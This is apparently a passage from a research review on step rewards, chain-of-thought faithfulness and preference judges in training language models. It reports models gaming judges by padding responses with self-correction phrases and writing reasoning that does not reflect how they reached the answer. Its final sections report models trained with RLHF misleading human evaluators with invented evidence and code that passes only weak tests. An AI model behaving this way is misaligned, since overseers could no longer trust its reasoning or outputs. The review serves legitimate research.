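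The second figure depends on how steps after a mistake are labeled. The judge was instructed to assume that earlier steps were correct, so a step that follows properly from a mistake counts as right. Uesato and colleagues count every step after the first mistake as wrong, which would lower the figure. The labels also don't show what went wrong in the 18 wrong answers with no step labeled wrong. A complete chain of valid steps can't end in a wrong answer, so the judge missed an error, the solution left something out, or the stored answer was wrong.

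Xie and colleagues then trained with a rubric for each problem, as Mang and colleagues had done, but attached each criterion to a step. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics by comparing right and wrong solutions. The criteria describe expected steps, known mistakes or optional insights. For the pen problem, an expected step might be finding that 12 pens cost £8 at full price, and a known mistake might be charging the customer the discount instead of the remainder. A smaller model selected the criteria that applied to a solution and assigned each one to a step.

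The rewards for the items in a step are added up and normalised across the solutions in the group, in the same way as GRPO's rewards. With $\tilde d_{i,k}$ for the normalised reward of step $k$ in response $i$, every token in that step receives the advantage

$$\hat A_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} + \tilde d_{i,k}$$

Here $r_i$ combines answer correctness with a small format reward. The opening of S2 can now have a positive rubric reward that offsets the penalty for its wrong answer. However, the normalisation compares steps by their position, and the third step of one solution may do something quite different from the third step of another.

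The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO that also trains on final answers.

| Training | 8B model (%) | 32B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| DAPO | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric, one score per response | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric, one score per step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

The last two rows use the same rubrics and judge, so they are reasonable evidence that crediting steps separately helps accuracy. With a much weaker 4-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model still averaged 71.0%.

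The evidence on soundness is much thinner. Xie and colleagues report a "Faithful Reasoning Rate" that rose from 34.5% with one score per response to 46.7% with one per step. Despite its name, the rate measures soundness, since it is the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong step. It comes from one attempt at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The model trained with one score per response had 12 right answers, two of them with a wrong step, and the model trained with step scores had 14, none with a wrong step. Sound solutions therefore rose from 10 to 14, half of the rise coming from two more right answers and half from having no flawed ones. If two flawed solutions fell at random among those 26 right answers, both would land in the group of 12 about 20% of the time. The untrained model had no flawed right answers either, but it had only four right answers. The comparison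 also leaves out DAPO, so it doesn't show how step scores affect soundness relative to training on answers alone.

### Better answers, worse reasoning

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared step and outcome rewards by training a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, using GRPO with groups of five. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The step reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Mixed rewards combined the two.

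The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and the other measures on 45 of them. *Trace validity* is the share of solutions free of contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps. Length deviation is the difference in the number of steps between a solution and the reference solution.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Trace validity | Steps matching the reference | Length deviation |
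|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |

In Palandye and colleagues' measurements, the model trained with the step-only reward had the lowest trace validity, the largest length deviation, and the smallest share of steps that matched the reference. Elsewhere in the paper, they also describe its solutions as overly long, with repeated steps and contradictions. Yet in their abstract they write that the step-only reward gave higher step validity and lengths closer to the reference than the outcome reward did. The abstract's claim about accuracy does match their measurements.

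This experiment is weak evidence that step rewards can improve answers while making reasoning less coherent. The difference in validity between 0.22 and 0.40 is 8 solutions out of 45, which chance could plausibly produce. The difference between 0.22 and 0.60 is 17 solutions, which is harder to attribute to chance. Each reward had only one training run, so the results could change with another random seed. A mixture of 10% step reward and 90% outcome reward scored 49.3%, below the outcome reward alone, but this difference may also be due to the random seed.

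The results make sense given what the reward measured. It checked calculations against a reference but did not require the text between them to be consistent, so a solution could have the right calculations and still contradict itself. The gain in accuracy is also unsurprising. The "step-only" reward covered the outcome too, since the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer. Like a reward for the share of tests passed, it can also distinguish between responses that all fail, which matters for a small model that often fails.

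### Whether outcome labels could be enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, question the need for step labels on theoretical grounds. They suppose that each step has a true reward and that a learner sees only the total for each solution. The learner fits a step reward function $\hat r$ so that its totals match the observed ones. With $n$ solutions of $H$ steps each, the estimated average reward $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ of any policy $\pi$ then differs from the true one $J(\pi)$ by at most about

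$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the learner considers and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The important quantity is $C$, which measures how much more often any particular step in any particular situation occurs under the policy than in the data. Bounds for step labels also depend on $C$, so the amount of data needed with outcome labels is larger by only a factor that grows modestly with $H$.

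The result is surprising because it applies to outcome labels even when the data contain very few whole solutions like the policy's. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options each, the options in the data were chosen at random, and the policy always takes the first option. Only about one solution in a million in the data matches the policy's throughout, but half take the policy's option at any given step. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, $C$ is only 2, and the learner can work out each step's contribution by comparing solutions that pass through the same situation but make different choices.

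This advantage largely disappears for a language model. Its situation at each step is the whole text so far, so two solutions that differ early never reach the same situation again. In the example, the policy's last step then occurs in one solution in a million, and $C$ rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues point this out when they discuss DPO on text. A real network can still recognise similar steps in different solutions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

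The theorem also doesn't apply to validity labels. It assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward, but validity labels don't, since S3 has no valid steps and a reward of 1, while S2 has three valid steps and a reward of 0. Outcome data may be enough to learn which steps lead to right answers, but the proof doesn't support the same conclusion about which steps are valid.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to preference pairs, where the error bound gains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. This version assumes that the worse response sometimes wins, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A verifier's labels never disagree, which corresponds to an unlimited reward range, so the bound is not useful for them.

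Another of their theorems concerns how to use value labels. Rewarding each step by the change in success rate preserves the best policy, but rewarding it by the success rate itself can lead to a worse one. In the pen problem, for example, S1 has success rates of 0.75, 0.875 and 1 after its three steps, which add up to 2.625. If the model repeats its second line, rewarding the success rate gives it another 0.875 for no progress. The changes in success rate add up to 0.375 with or without the repetition.

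In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) also recommend rewarding changes, and they raise a more basic objection to validity labels. They argue that a policy may need to take trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while exploring for an answer, so a step reward should measure progress towards the answer, not mathematical correctness.

Measuring progress with the policy's own continuations adds nothing, because reinforcement learning on the outcome already computes the same advantages. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a second model, the *prover*, and reward each step by

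$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step, $A^\mu$ is the change in the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. A very weak prover fails from everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from everywhere, so neither can tell good steps from bad. The best provers were of intermediate strength relative to the policy, and some were weaker than it. With Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, this reward improved accuracy by more than 6% over an outcome reward model and needed five to six times fewer samples.

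These results are a good reason to prefer progress to validity when only the answer matters, but they don't show that the reasoning is sound. In the pen example, the second step of S3 makes the most progress of any step. A strong prover would help little, because it might correct the false price of £24, and the first error would then go unpenalised. A developer who wants sound solutions still needs labels that penalise errors even when the final answer is correct.

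### Exploitation, cost and reference bias

DeepSeek gave practical reasons for leaving step reward models out of R1. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, judging an intermediate step is difficult, and policies learn to exploit the reward model, which then needs retraining. R1's success shows that a capable model can learn a great deal without step labels, but it is not a controlled test of what step labels would have added.

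Later work has only partly solved each of these problems. Xie and colleagues made the model number its steps under headings. When they removed the normalisation across solutions, training collapsed and the model put everything in a single step. Their judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of rubric items, but on only 80.7% of decisions about which step an item belonged to, so some of the reward goes to the wrong step.

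Exploitation appeared as a rise in self-correction phrases, from an average of 0.9 per response before training to 25.4 with one rubric score per response and 14.8 with step scores. Xie and colleagues interpret much of this as an attempt to look thorough to the judge. Keeping the answer reward separate from the rubric reward may have limited the effect but did not prevent it. Exploitation also doesn't require a learned judge. Palandye and colleagues used a program as the reward, and it still produced long, repetitive solutions.

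A step reward model can also become less useful as the policy improves. In *Math-Shepherd*, choosing solutions with the step reward model was more accurate than majority voting on competition problems before reinforcement learning (37.3% against 35.1%), but less accurate afterwards (41.1% against 42.3%). Training still raised one model's first-choice accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1% with step rewards, and to 81.8% with an outcome reward model. The policy could have learned to exploit the step reward model, or its solutions could just have become unlike those the reward model had learned from. Either way, a developer would need fresh labels to continue.

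New human labels are expensive, and many are unusable. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of theirs because annotators disagreed or the problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues collected almost 1.1 million labels and kept 800,000. They reduced the cost by showing annotators convincing solutions with wrong answers, and estimated from simulations that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. But this selection leaves out most solutions with right answers, and only those can be false positives, where faulty reasoning reaches the right answer.

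Automatic value labels avoid the expense of human labeling and can work better for choosing answers. On competition problems, the *Math-Shepherd* reward model outperformed one trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. The automatic data set was four times as large and came from models more like the ones being tested, which may explain the result. The test also scored only final answers, which value labels are meant to predict, so it doesn't show that automatic labels identify invalid steps better than people do.

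Reference solutions make labelling easier but can bias it. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a reference solution, while Lightman and colleagues gave them only the final answer so that they wouldn't favour one method. The bias is strongest when a program compares steps with the reference. If the reference for the pen problem multiplies £8 by 0.75, the valid step in S2 that works out a £2 discount doesn't match it and earns no reward. Rubrics drawn from several solutions allow more variety, but Xie and colleagues acknowledge that all of theirs came from one model and may leave out valid approaches that it rarely uses.

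## Faithful reasoning: whether the written steps produced the answer

Step labels and rubrics can show that a solution's steps are valid, but not that the model used them. Reasoning is *faithful* if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. S1 and S5 contain the same sound steps, but only S1 is faithful, because the model that wrote S5 had its answer before it wrote the steps. Reasoning can also be faithful without being sound. S3 uses a bad method, but it is faithful if the model did reach 6 by charging £2 for every pen and then taking a quarter of the total.

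### Labels that depend only on the text

S1 and S5 have identical text, so no label $\ell(x, y)$ that depends only on the prompt and the response can separate them. Even if a developer knew the difference and stored them as a pair with S1 as the winner, DPO could not learn from that pair. The two log-probabilities are equal, so the margin is always zero and the two score-gradients cancel.

Turning a verifier's results into pairs therefore loses no information about faithfulness. A faithfulness label must also depend on the model's parameters, so it has the form $F(\theta, x, y)$. Further training can make an offline faithfulness label wrong even if the text stays the same. For example, "the answer depended on the second step" may be true of the model that was tested but false after more training. A right answer to the pen problem stays right whichever model writes it, so offline correctness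 labels only become less relevant as the policy changes.

### Changing the steps to see if the answer changes

Researchers look for evidence of faithfulness by interfering with the reasoning. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. The truncation test cuts the reasoning off at successive points and makes the model answer at once. If the cut comes after 12/3 = 4 in S1, a model that needs its steps will often get the answer wrong, while the model behind S5 will still answer 6. The other test inserts a mistake and lets the model continue. If the second step becomes 4 × 2 = 10, a model that follows its steps answers 7.5, while the model behind S5 still answers 6.

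Neither test is conclusive. A model may answer 6 after the inserted mistake because it noticed the mistake and corrected it. After a cut, a model may be able to finish an easy problem without writing more, even though it used the written steps in its original response.

Different interventions can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write some reasoning about an image and then rate its quality. Before any reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings. Replacing the model's reasoning with its reasoning about a different image lowered that correlation to 0.05, and the ratings instead had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings of the other image, so the model was following whatever its reasoning said. But replacing the reasoning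 with meaningless filler of the same length raised the original correlation with people's ratings by 0.05, so the model didn't need the reasoning to rate the image.

### What training on final answers does to the link

A reward for right answers gives a model no particular reason to use its reasoning. Split a response into the written reasoning $c$ and the final answer $a$. Its log-probability is then

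$$\log \pi_\theta(c, a \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

GRPO and DPO both adjust this sum. The last term can rise because the model gets better at drawing the answer from its reasoning, or because it learns to get the answer directly from the problem. The reward and the preference labels are the same in both cases.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured which route models take in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. Their first measure, *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), is a finer version of the truncation test. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has to answer after the first $k$ of its $T$ reasoning tokens. Then

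$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and increases as they become more different. Bernoulli($p$) is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. Here the event is that the model gives that answer. For S5, $p_k$ is near 1 from the start, so CIR is about zero. If the model behind S1 gives the answer 6 a probability of 0.1 through its first two steps and 1 during the third, and the steps are equally long, CIR is about 0.35 with natural logarithms.

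Averaging over tokens can understate how much early steps matter. If a model solves the problem in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest rechecking, the same probabilities give a CIR of 0.05, even though the early steps determined the answer.

The second measure, *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), tests whether the text contains enough to reach an answer. The researchers delete the final answer from the reasoning, which leaves $c'$, and have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, derive an answer twice, with the question and without it:

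$$\mathrm{SR} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{a}(x, c') = \hat{a}(c') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the second model's answer. Reasoning such as "find the full price, then apply the discount" fails, because nobody can compute £6 from it without the question. SR depends only on the text, so S1 and S5 get the same SR score, and only CIR can differ between them.

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates and checks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on those tasks the model had more or less settled on its answer before it began to reason. Measures that started low usually stayed low. On one logic puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder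 text from the prompt, as its reasoning.

To test whether the reasoning was useful, the researchers trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, reasoning first was 18 points more accurate. The written steps therefore seem to contribute little on tasks where both scores are low.

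Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. That threshold is rough, since on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 while accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. The 7-billion-parameter model's SR also generally improved during training. The experiment shows that a developer can't rely on rewarding answers to make reasoning more faithful, especially on puzzles that a model can solve without written steps. It doesn't show that this reward usually makes reasoning less faithful, because CIR did not fall on 21 of the 40 tasks.

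Han, Lee and Do (2026) compared models at different stages of training on *RFEval*, a benchmark of 7,186 problems in seven areas. They started the model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed passage that pointed to a particular wrong answer, then let the model continue. The reasoning counts as faithful if it meets two conditions. The original and new responses must each be consistent, meaning that they explain any change of position. The inserted passage must also change the position that the reasoning or the answer takes. The table gives the percentage of faithful cases for two families of 7-billion-parameter models.

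| Training stage | MiMo (%) | Olmo 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 10 to 14 points, but reinforcement learning straight after pretraining hardly changed it. The researchers compared models that developers had already released, so other changes between stages, such as a round of preference training, may have contributed to the drop.

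The definition also affects the result. Under its second condition, a model that openly rejects the inserted mistake and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful, because its answer did not change. Some of the drop could come from models getting better at recovering from errors. However, most failures across the twelve models in the main comparison violated the first condition. In a typical case, called a silent correction, the model accepts the flawed passage in its reasoning but ignores it in its answer. The reader gets an incorrect explanation of how the model reached the correct answer, but a verifier still gives the response full reward.

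Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found a similar drift in models that answer questions about images. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, mostly on counting and spatial relations. Accuracy rose, but the share of responses whose reasoning agreed with the final answer generally fell. They call this agreement faithfulness and use another model to judge it from the text. Disagreement is good evidence that the written conclusion did not produce the answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it did, since S5 agrees with its answer perfectly. The researchers also warn that results varied greatly between random seeds, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data.

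### Teaching the model to reason before rewarding answers

Yu and colleagues tested one remedy, a little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. The table gives approximate values after the later reinforcement learning.

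| Example solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. This may be because the model had never sampled a useful derivation on these tasks, so the reward had none to reinforce.

Supervised training does not always make a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two question-answering data sets generally made its answers depend less on its reasoning, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, likewise found that supervised fine-tuning weakened the causal link from reasoning to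 answer. The content of the training examples probably matters more than the training method. Yu and colleagues chose examples to show intermediate work that another reader could follow.

### Adding faithfulness to the reward

Their other remedy needs no example solutions. It adds one of the two measures to the reward for a right answer:

$$r = r_{\mathrm{answer}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\mathrm{answer}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

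Each version improved the measure it rewarded and generally the other one too, with about the same final accuracy as rewarding answers alone. A model could easily raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning after removing paraphrases of the question, and SR still rose. The improvement in the measure that wasn't part of the reward is the best evidence that the model did more than exploit the formula. But it doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, because a model that depends completely on invalid steps also has a high CIR.

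The CIR reward also works less directly than it seems to. Because CIR depends on the parameters, the gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_y\big[F(\theta, x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_y\big[F(\theta,x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_\theta F(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

GRPO treats the reward as a fixed number, so it uses only the first part, which makes texts more likely if their answers currently depend on their steps. The second part would directly make a given text's answer depend more on its steps. DPO on pairs ranked by CIR would also leave out this second part.

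*Drop the Act* (2026) intervenes on a model by making it answer early, finds the first point at which it already gives the correct answer, and labels every later step as unnecessary. The labels train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and takes less compute than the intervention. During GRPO, the probe's score determines whether a response keeps its verifier reward or gets zero. But the activations come from a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the policy's text, so the score is a fixed function of the text and would be the same for S1 and S5. It measures which steps the original model would have needed, and these may differ more and more from the steps the policy needs as training goes on.

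*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in yet another sense. Its models answer questions from a set of documents, and a step is faithful if the evidence needed for the answer supports it, which is closer to soundness. In a response with a positive advantage, only the supported steps receive credit, and in one with a negative advantage, only the unsupported steps receive blame. The reward for the final answer also discourages guessing. If the starting model is right on a share $x_0$ of questions and wrong on a share $y_0$, the reward is $y_0$ for a right answer, $-x_0$ for a wrong one, and zero for declining to answer an answerable question. Guessing then has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds $x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong, which would put that threshold at 78%.

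During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while it barely changed under ordinary GRPO. Averaged over three benchmarks, the trained model answered 82.4% of questions correctly and 7.3% wrongly, compared with 82.8% and 14.4% for GRPO. Accuracy fell to 79.8% with only the new answer reward and to 77.8% with only the step weighting. The full method thus improved the reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy, but it required data that list the evidence for each question. The experiments also did not test whether the supported steps produced the answers.

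### When faithfulness and accuracy conflict

Sivakumaran and colleagues start from the idea that reasoning is more likely to be faithful if others can follow it to the same answer. In their method, REMUL, the policy writes a solution, and the researchers cut it at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three other language models, the listeners, each continue the solution from all three cuts. The policy earns a point each time a listener reaches the policy's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so the maximum is nine. This reward also depends only on the text and would be the same for S1 and S5. The researchers then tested the trained policy with interventions, which can show whether the reward indirectly changed how the policy uses its reasoning.

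The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks. The third column shows how often the model mentions a hint in the prompt when that hint changed its answer. In the last two columns, a higher score means that cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes lowers accuracy more, so the answers depend more on the steps.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Mentions the hint (%) | Truncation | Inserted mistakes |
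|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Right answers | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Listeners' agreement | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Both added together | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| Mentioning hints | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 | 0.672 |
| Listeners' agreement, then separate training on answers | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 0.728 |

Rewarding right answers raised accuracy and lowered all three measures of faithfulness, while rewarding agreement lowered accuracy and raised all three. Part of this contrast could be an artefact, because a model that is wrong more often may also look more dependent on its reasoning at every cut. But that can't explain the last row, where accuracy and dependence both rose above the untrained model's. For that row, the researchers first trained on agreement, then fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on the correct final answers,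 without computing a loss on the reasoning.

When the two rewards were added together, the reward for correctness stopped improving during training. Yu and colleagues didn't have this problem when they added CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer, so the conflict isn't inevitable. The weights may be one reason for the difference. Under the formula in the REMUL paper, a right answer was worth three points and full agreement nine, so a wrong answer that every listener reached could earn three times as much as a right one that none of them reached. The models, tasks and amounts of training data also differed.

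The model rewarded for mentioning hints mentioned them far more often, but its answers depended less on its reasoning than the untrained model's did. This held on both tests and all four benchmarks. Lower accuracy can't explain the difference, since it should have raised both scores. Rewarding reasoning for reading like an honest account can therefore make it less informative about how the model reached its answer.

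Zhao and colleagues rewarded a right answer only if the reasoning agreed with it. This kept reasoning and answers consistent, but it caused a problem when combined with training examples meant to make the model robust to misleading text. In those runs, 40% of the counting and spatial questions came with a hint, either a caption or an opening line of reasoning, that was correct half the time. The model could easily be both right and consistent by following a correct hint, so training collapsed onto that shortcut and the model didn't learn to tell good hints from bad ones.

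A reward for looking methodical can be just as uninformative. Han and colleagues applied a published reward for step-by-step reasoning to the outputs of four DeepSeek models. Responses that contradicted themselves scored 0.67 on average and consistent ones 0.63, so training on that reward would not encourage consistency.

### Are pairs better or worse than rewards?

Direct comparisons of DPO and reinforcement learning on faithfulness are rare. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares the two on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At the largest size, GRPO outperformed DPO by 56.4% on an automatic test of whether one text follows from another, and by 29.9% in the scores of a language-model judge. DPO's improvements were more consistent across model sizes. Both measures evaluate the text, so they test how well the reasoning supports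 the answer but can't show which method makes a model use its reasoning.

The image-quality experiments offer indirect evidence about cardinal and ordinal rewards. Li and colleagues tested models trained with GRPO on one or the other. The cardinal reward checks whether a rating is close to people's average rating, and the ordinal reward checks whether the ratings of two images put them in the right order. The table shows the results on one data set when the researchers replaced each model's reasoning with its reasoning about a different image.

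| 7-billion-parameter model | Correlation with people's ratings, own reasoning | Same, swapped reasoning | Correlation with ratings of the other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Rewarded for close ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Rewarded for correct order | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

Both trained models relied more on the image and less on the written reasoning, and the one rewarded for order relied on the reasoning least. The same difference appeared in all four combinations of training and test data. These results don't show that pairs of responses would have the same effect, because the comparisons were between images, both rewards were optimized with GRPO, and the two training recipes came from different research groups. Scale also mattered, since a 32-billion-parameter model rewarded for close ratings still largely followed the swapped reasoning.

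The trained models' reasoning had nevertheless become more useful. The untrained model's correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88 when it received the reasoning of the model rewarded for close ratings. Someone who judged the reasoning only by its content would have seen an improvement, even though the model that wrote it now depended on it less.

Bao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can also weaken the link between the written steps and the answer, and that increasing model size alone did not restore it. The reward model was fitted to people's preferences, so their result doesn't separate the effect of comparing responses from the effect of what people prefer.

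Preference pairs can carry information about faithfulness if their labels contain it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) samples several pieces of reasoning for each question, scores them with a faithfulness measure, and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. Training is offline because the measures take a lot of computation, so the labels can go out of date. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) had earlier built pairs in which correct reasoning beats reasoning that is irrelevant or belongs to an altered version of the question. Such pairs can teach a model which reasoning fits a question, but the labels would be the same for a model that ignored the reasoning when it answered.

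Pairs ranked by a faithfulness measure, like other preference pairs, don't record how faithful each response is or how far apart the two are. Even if a model's answers are all fixed before it writes the steps, the less unfaithful response in each pair is still labeled as preferred. A fair comparison of pairs and rewards would train one model on each, using the same sampled responses and CIR scores, and then measure both models' faithfulness with a different intervention.

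## When a judge's preference replaces the verifier

In most of the experiments so far, a verifier, a program with access to the right answer, picked the winning response. Preference data more often come from a judge, a person or model that compares two responses without that access. Both produce labels in the same format, so it is easy to blame the format for the judge's mistakes. A verifier always ranks a right answer above a wrong one, but correctness affects a judge's label only as far as the judge can recognise it.

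Suppose a judge compares a right response with a wrong one, picks the right one with probability $a$, and errs at random. With one such pair per problem, the average first step of DPO is

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(2a-1)\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average score-gradients of right and wrong responses. A perfect verifier has $a = 1$. A judge who is right 75% of the time gives a step half as long in the same direction, and more data can make up for that. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm. If the judge favours confident wording, training makes confident wording more common in right and wrong answers alike, and more labels from the same judge only teach the pattern more precisely.

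A judge also labels pairs that a verifier would drop because both responses are right or both are wrong. These make up half of random pairs at a pass rate of 50%, and 82% at a pass rate of 10% or 90%. Correctness can't decide these pairs, so their labels reflect something else, such as clarity, length or tone.

Researchers can measure what a judge misses by choosing tasks with known answers and hiding the answers from the judge.

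### More approval without more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a policy trains against a reward model, an automatic stand-in for people's approval. Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy, based on Llama-2-7B, chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In one run, the reward model was trained on preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models. In another, it was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments like the policy's.

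The second task was programming. In a pilot study, people checked programs using an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in its suite and 0 otherwise. They used the full suite, which averaged 34 tests, as the ground truth for correctness.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model wrote them. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

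| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | People's verdicts that were wrong, before → after (%) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on answers | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena pairs | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

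True accuracy barely changed, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong outputs. In the first row, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained policy supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the policy's wrong answers misled people far less often.

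Only the middle row involves preference pairs. The same pattern appeared when the reward was a program that ran too few tests, so the comparison format was not the cause.

The study's findings on QuALITY have a simpler explanation than a general tendency of RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The policy received only a short part of it, which for 86–88% of the questions was not enough to determine the answer. A policy without that information can increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively, and a reward model without the passage can't penalise a wrong choice. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained policies gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Accuracy in the original Chatbot Arena run was about 52% before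 training and 50% after, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

The three researchers then repeated that run with the newer Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the passage. True accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The reward model was trained on human preferences in both runs, so this is good evidence that training against a preference-trained judge can improve correctness if the judge can check answers against the source text.

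Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the other QuALITY run or the training on programs. The programming set-up had a milder form of the same fault, as it cut short about a third of the problem statements. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the study measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. If so, the experiment still shows what happens when a judge has to approve answers that they cannot check.

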